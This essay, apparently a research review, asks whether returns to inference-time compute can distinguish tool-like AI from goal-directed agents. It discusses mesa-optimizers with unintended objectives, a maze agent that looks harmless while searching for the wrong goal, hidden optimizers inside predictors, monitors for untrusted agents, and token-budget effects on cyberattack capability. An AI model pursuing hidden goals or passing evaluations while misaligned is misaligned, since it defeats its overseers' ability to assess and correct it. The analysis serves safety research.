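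When a vote replaces a perfect checker, the best split of the budget is somewhere between many short chains and a few long ones. *Parallel-Probe* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drew 128 chains per problem from small models and forced an intermediate answer every 500 tokens. At the same total budget, accuracy varied a lot with the number and length of the chains, and neither more chains nor longer ones always helped. On average, the answer that eventually won the vote took the lead when the chains had run for 31% of the length of the longest, so most of the later tokens did not change the answer.

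### What an advantage at equal compute shows

If one long chain beats many short ones that use the same total compute, its later steps must be using its earlier ones. Search can do this. In the knight puzzle, a tree search of 100 simulations plays the quiet move, so eight separate searches of that size all vote for it. A single search of 800 simulations finds the checkmate, because its later simulations build on the tree from its earlier ones.

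Plain calculation can also require one long chain rather than many short ones. One machine that does 16 steps can multiply two four-digit numbers, while eight machines that do two steps each all stop after the same two products. The two-path graphs of Mirtaheri and colleagues are a cleaner example because neither path offers a choice at any point. A chain that starts at one end only has to follow the path, yet short chains still fail however many there are. Adding junctions makes the task more like search, but long chains have an advantage even without them.

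A model may still be searching even when parallel samples do better than longer reasoning. The CountDown model that did worse than independent sampling wrote out its search in full.

The content of long reasoning chains is more informative about search than their performance advantage. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies steps in reasoning traces that a model could have carried out in parallel, and divides them into subtasks, which are all needed for the answer, and trials, which are alternative attempts at the same thing. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, trials made up 65.5% of these steps for DeepSeek-V4 and 73.8% for DeepSeek-R1. On a set of mathematics problems, the shares were 58.1% and 68.5%. Trials are much closer to search than subtasks are, so this is decent evidence that these models try alternatives when questions are hard.

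But these are the steps that could have run in parallel. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to run such branches side by side, it answered about 1.7 times as fast with competitive accuracy. Parallel samples may therefore be able to partly replace the part of long reasoning that looks most like search, at least where something can recognise the successful trial. Zhang and colleagues' figures for closed models such as GPT-5.5, where trials made up 76.1%, come from summaries of the reasoning, since the companies hide the original text.

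## Do returns to compute show whether a system is a tool or an agent?

A navigation program that finds a route when someone asks for one is a tool. An agent observes its surroundings and acts on them to achieve goals. If those goals differ from what its developers intended, making the agent more capable also makes it more dangerous. If returns curves could distinguish tools from agents, they would provide a safety test that is easy to run.

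### From search to agency

The inference from returns to agency has three steps:

1. A dangerous agent finds its actions by searching for the ones that score well on some objective.
2. A system that searches gains from more inference-time compute, and other systems do not.
3. A system with flat returns is therefore not searching, so it is a tool.

The link between search and danger comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for whatever scores high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. They call a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

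They do not infer anything from returns curves, but their account of why training would produce search gives the inference its best support. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of options, so picking the best of 1,024 options takes 10 bits. Training can do this work in advance by tuning heuristics, or the finished network can do it at run time. Training has to spread its tuning over every situation the network may meet, while the network only has to solve the one in front of it. If there are N situations that each need a different policy, the optimization applied to each is

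(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Here P is the number of bits training can supply, x is the number the network supplies at run time, and f(x) is the number of training bits needed to build such a network. Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x². With 20 situations, the best network does 1 bit of search and has trained heuristics worth 49.5 bits for each situation. With 200 situations, it is best to use all 1,000 training bits to build a network that does 10 bits of search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but it explains why they expect varied tasks to favour search.

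Under the model in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a returns curve seems to measure how much optimization a system does at runtime. If extra time adds nothing, training presumably did the optimization beforehand. In 2019 the paper treated this as the usual case, because developers spent far more compute on training models than on running them. The result would be "simply a network of highly-tuned heuristics rather than a mesa-optimizer". Such a network also seems safer, since only further training can change its heuristics, whereas a mesa-optimizer can work out new actions in a situation nobody foresaw.

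Hubinger and colleagues write that being an optimizer is "not a property of its input-output behavior". A returns curve is more informative than a result at one budget, but it still records only behaviour. MuZero had flat returns on most tasks while running a tree search, and a maze network had rising returns while filling in dead ends. Hubinger and colleagues also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but add that it is "unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient".

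### Search without goals of its own

Suppose a route planner has to order ten delivery stops. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, and the planner tries as many as it can before the driver wants to leave. With more time it finds shorter routes, so its returns rise. Then it outputs a route and stops. Nothing in the program depends on whether the driver follows the route or anyone runs the program again. It is still an optimizer under the 2019 definition, which explicitly includes planning algorithms.

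Hubinger and colleagues reply that the most worrying optimizers are those whose objectives and search procedures generalise to the real world, and the planner's objective covers only distances on a map. The distinction is sensible, but a returns curve gives no information about it.

In some cases, the curve can make an agent that searches look like one that doesn't. In one of their examples, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things. The two are indistinguishable in training, and extra compute would help both equally. In mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, more compute makes the red-seeking version better at reaching red things but doesn't improve its score at reaching doors. A tester who counts doors would see a flat or falling curve and might conclude that the agent was a harmless bundle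 of heuristics, when it was actually searching competently for the wrong thing.

### Goals without rising returns

A system can also pursue a goal without gaining anything from extra compute. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that agency has three pillars: affordances (the range of actions open to the system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this standard a chess AI is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They say a network that proposes its move instantly relies on "a form of implicit planning".

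Their example of two classifiers, systems that sort inputs into classes, separates goals from returns to compute more cleanly. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities isn't goal-directed, but one trained with twice as much weight on one class has a preference for that class. Both answer in a single forward pass, so neither has returns to measure. The preference is very thin, and nobody would call the second classifier dangerous, but it shows that training can produce a preference without any search at run time.

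The corridor agent from the work on learned thinking is a less artificial case. With enough training, it stopped thinking and walked straight to its reward. Its goal had not changed, but its returns to compute had disappeared.

The best defence of the argument is that such goals are brittle. Hubinger and colleagues contrast plants, which follow heuristics that evolution selected, with animals that have nervous systems and can work out new behaviour for themselves. Like a plant, a policy made of heuristics should fail in an unfamiliar situation instead of finding another way to its goal. Consistent with this, the searchless chess network dropped from third to fifth place when the pieces started in a random order. So flat returns may be mildly reassuring about unfamiliar situations, but not about familiar ones, and developers try to train their models on as many situations as possible.

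### Adding a loop

Users can also build an agent around a model that isn't one. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who asks a question-answering system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, adds the resulting observations to the next question, and repeats. The loop supplies the memory and the goal that the model lacks. Bengio and colleagues also say that a language model trained only to predict text is not goal-directed, but that the right program around it can make it behave as if it were.

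The model's answer to any one question may not improve with more compute, but the system as a whole can improve with every round because it gets feedback on what went wrong. Outer searches had a similar effect on distilled chess networks. A returns curve for the model alone would not show this improvement.

### A predictor that should improve with compute

Bengio and colleagues propose a system, Scientist AI, that would have rising returns to compute and no goals. One part generates explanations of the data, and the other estimates the probability of an answer to a question, taking possible explanations into account. They expect the system to become "safer and more accurate with additional computing power". This is mainly a claim about training compute. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability given the data and the system's prior assumptions, and more training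 brings the network closer to it.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also expect gains at run time. The network could answer at once, or first spend time generating explanations and arguments, which they compare to AlphaGo's tree search and to chains of thought. They describe the slower mode as averaging over a sample of explanations.

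Suppose someone asks whether an action would cause harm. One explanation of the data has a probability of 70% and implies a 10% chance of harm, while the other has a probability of 30% and implies a 90% chance. The overall chance of harm is therefore 34%. A system that settled on the likelier explanation would estimate 10%. One that samples a single explanation would estimate 10% or 90%, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard error to 3.7 points. The returns curve rises because averaging more samples reduces random error, as it does when a program estimates π from random points.

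The proposed system may also search, since it would look for explanations that reduce its uncertainty. Its designers describe both planning and generating explanations as optimization problems. They call the system non-agentic for reasons unrelated to returns to compute. It must give the correct probability, so it can't choose an answer for its effects. Its training never rewards it for the consequences of its answers, and it keeps no memory from one question to the next. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) summarises the plan as limiting affordances and goal-directedness while pursuing intelligence. A returns curve mostly reflects intelligence rather than the other two.

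Nobody has yet built such a system at the scale of current frontier models, so it can't show that a general predictor with rising returns would be safe. An obvious objection is that an optimizer with its own goals might emerge inside the network anyway. The 2026 paper replies with a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training losses, before training favours any of them. C is the factor by which training can increase that share. Suppose a serious harm requires the predictor to underestimate the danger on 20 separate questions, and a random predictor has a 10% chance of doing so on each. If the errors are independent, R is 10^−20. Even if C is a billion, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is only 10^−11.

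The calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. A single hidden optimizer could produce all 20 errors, so it might be far more common than 20 coincidences. Bengio and colleagues answer that the pattern of errors is rare whatever causes it, and that nothing in training favours it. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that training might favour an optimizer, because a search is a compact way to encode a complicated policy and training tends to favour compact solutions. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors argued that a network with limited compute will predict less accurately if it uses some of that compute for secret plans. On that argument, more run-time compute during training would weaken this protection against hidden goals, even as it improved the predictions.

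The 2026 paper also suggests a different behavioural sign of intention, "reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behavior would reach only with vanishing probability". This is more relevant to safety than a returns curve because it concerns outcomes. But a bottle cap also reliably keeps water in a bottle, and Hubinger and colleagues use it as an example of something that a designer optimized but that optimizes nothing itself. The sign is therefore most useful for outcomes that nobody asked for and that training did not reward.

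The proposal's designers acknowledge that someone could add a loop. They propose having another copy of the system estimate the probability of harm and block the answer if that probability is too high, though they say that technical measures alone are not enough. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, says that the formal safety case does not by itself cover agents built on top of the predictor, and that it is now working on such agents. Bengio told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that companies could meanwhile use non-agentic predictors to monitor the untrusted agents they already have.

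### What an evaluation at one budget misses

A returns curve is much better evidence of how capable a system could become without further training than of whether it is a tool or an agent. How capable it could become matters for safety in either case.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured returns to inference-time compute by giving models much larger token budgets than evaluations usually allow. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and sometimes needed 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tests by about 25%. With budgets below 30 million tokens, no model completed "The Last Ones", a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

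These gains arise because longer tasks need more tokens. The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows as a power law in the time a skilled person would take, with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. A task that would take a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so an agent that fails them may only have run out of tokens.

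Measured capability can depend heavily on the token budget. For the strongest models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the 80% time horizon (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If a regulator approved a model because it could manage only two-hour attacks, anyone willing to pay for 20 times as many tokens could get fourteen-hour attacks from the same weights. If token prices later fell by a factor of 20, the larger budget would cost what the smaller one originally did.

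The token budget also affects estimates of progress. Among models released over the past year, the length of tasks they could complete grew about 60% faster at a budget of 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models make better use of large budgets. This is an average, and newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

On HealthBench's medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. The same models had steep curves on one kind of task and flat curves on another, so using the shape of the curve to identify agents would classify a model as an agent when it writes code and a tool when it discusses medicine.

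Evaluators could report the whole curve instead of a single score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends this, using the high-budget end to indicate what a well-funded attacker could do and the low-budget end to indicate what someone with few resources could do. It also warns that a curve may be flat because the test limits the agent. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", at which a model has stopped reaching harder tasks. These budgets can be large. In its evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AISI expected performance to keep improving beyond its limit of 100 million tokens.

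### Rules that count only training compute

Many AI rules use training compute to decide which models need scrutiny. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the thresholds in the EU's AI Act work this way, and so they miss capability that users add at run time. The paper describes a growing consensus that such thresholds remain useful for deciding which models to examine first but cannot be the only safeguard. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) warned that rapid growth in inference compute during deployment would derail this approach to regulation.

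He expected different effects if companies mostly use the extra inference compute during training. They could then distil the results into the next model, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches. The new model could be more capable than its predecessor was with a large inference budget, even if its own returns to inference compute were flat. Regulators would therefore also need to count the inference compute used to make it.

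Researchers disagree about what inference scaling means for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ord argues that inference scaling would make them less important, presumably because downloading a model is of little use to someone who can't pay to run it at length. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) argues that smaller models can match larger ones by using more inference compute, so malicious users may turn to open-weight models rather than try to get around the safeguards on commercial ones.

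Either effect could dominate, depending on the models' returns curves. AISI's finding that newer models gain more from large budgets suggests that an older open model will often fall further behind the frontier as budgets rise. It could still become capable enough to cause harm, since an attacker doesn't need the best model.
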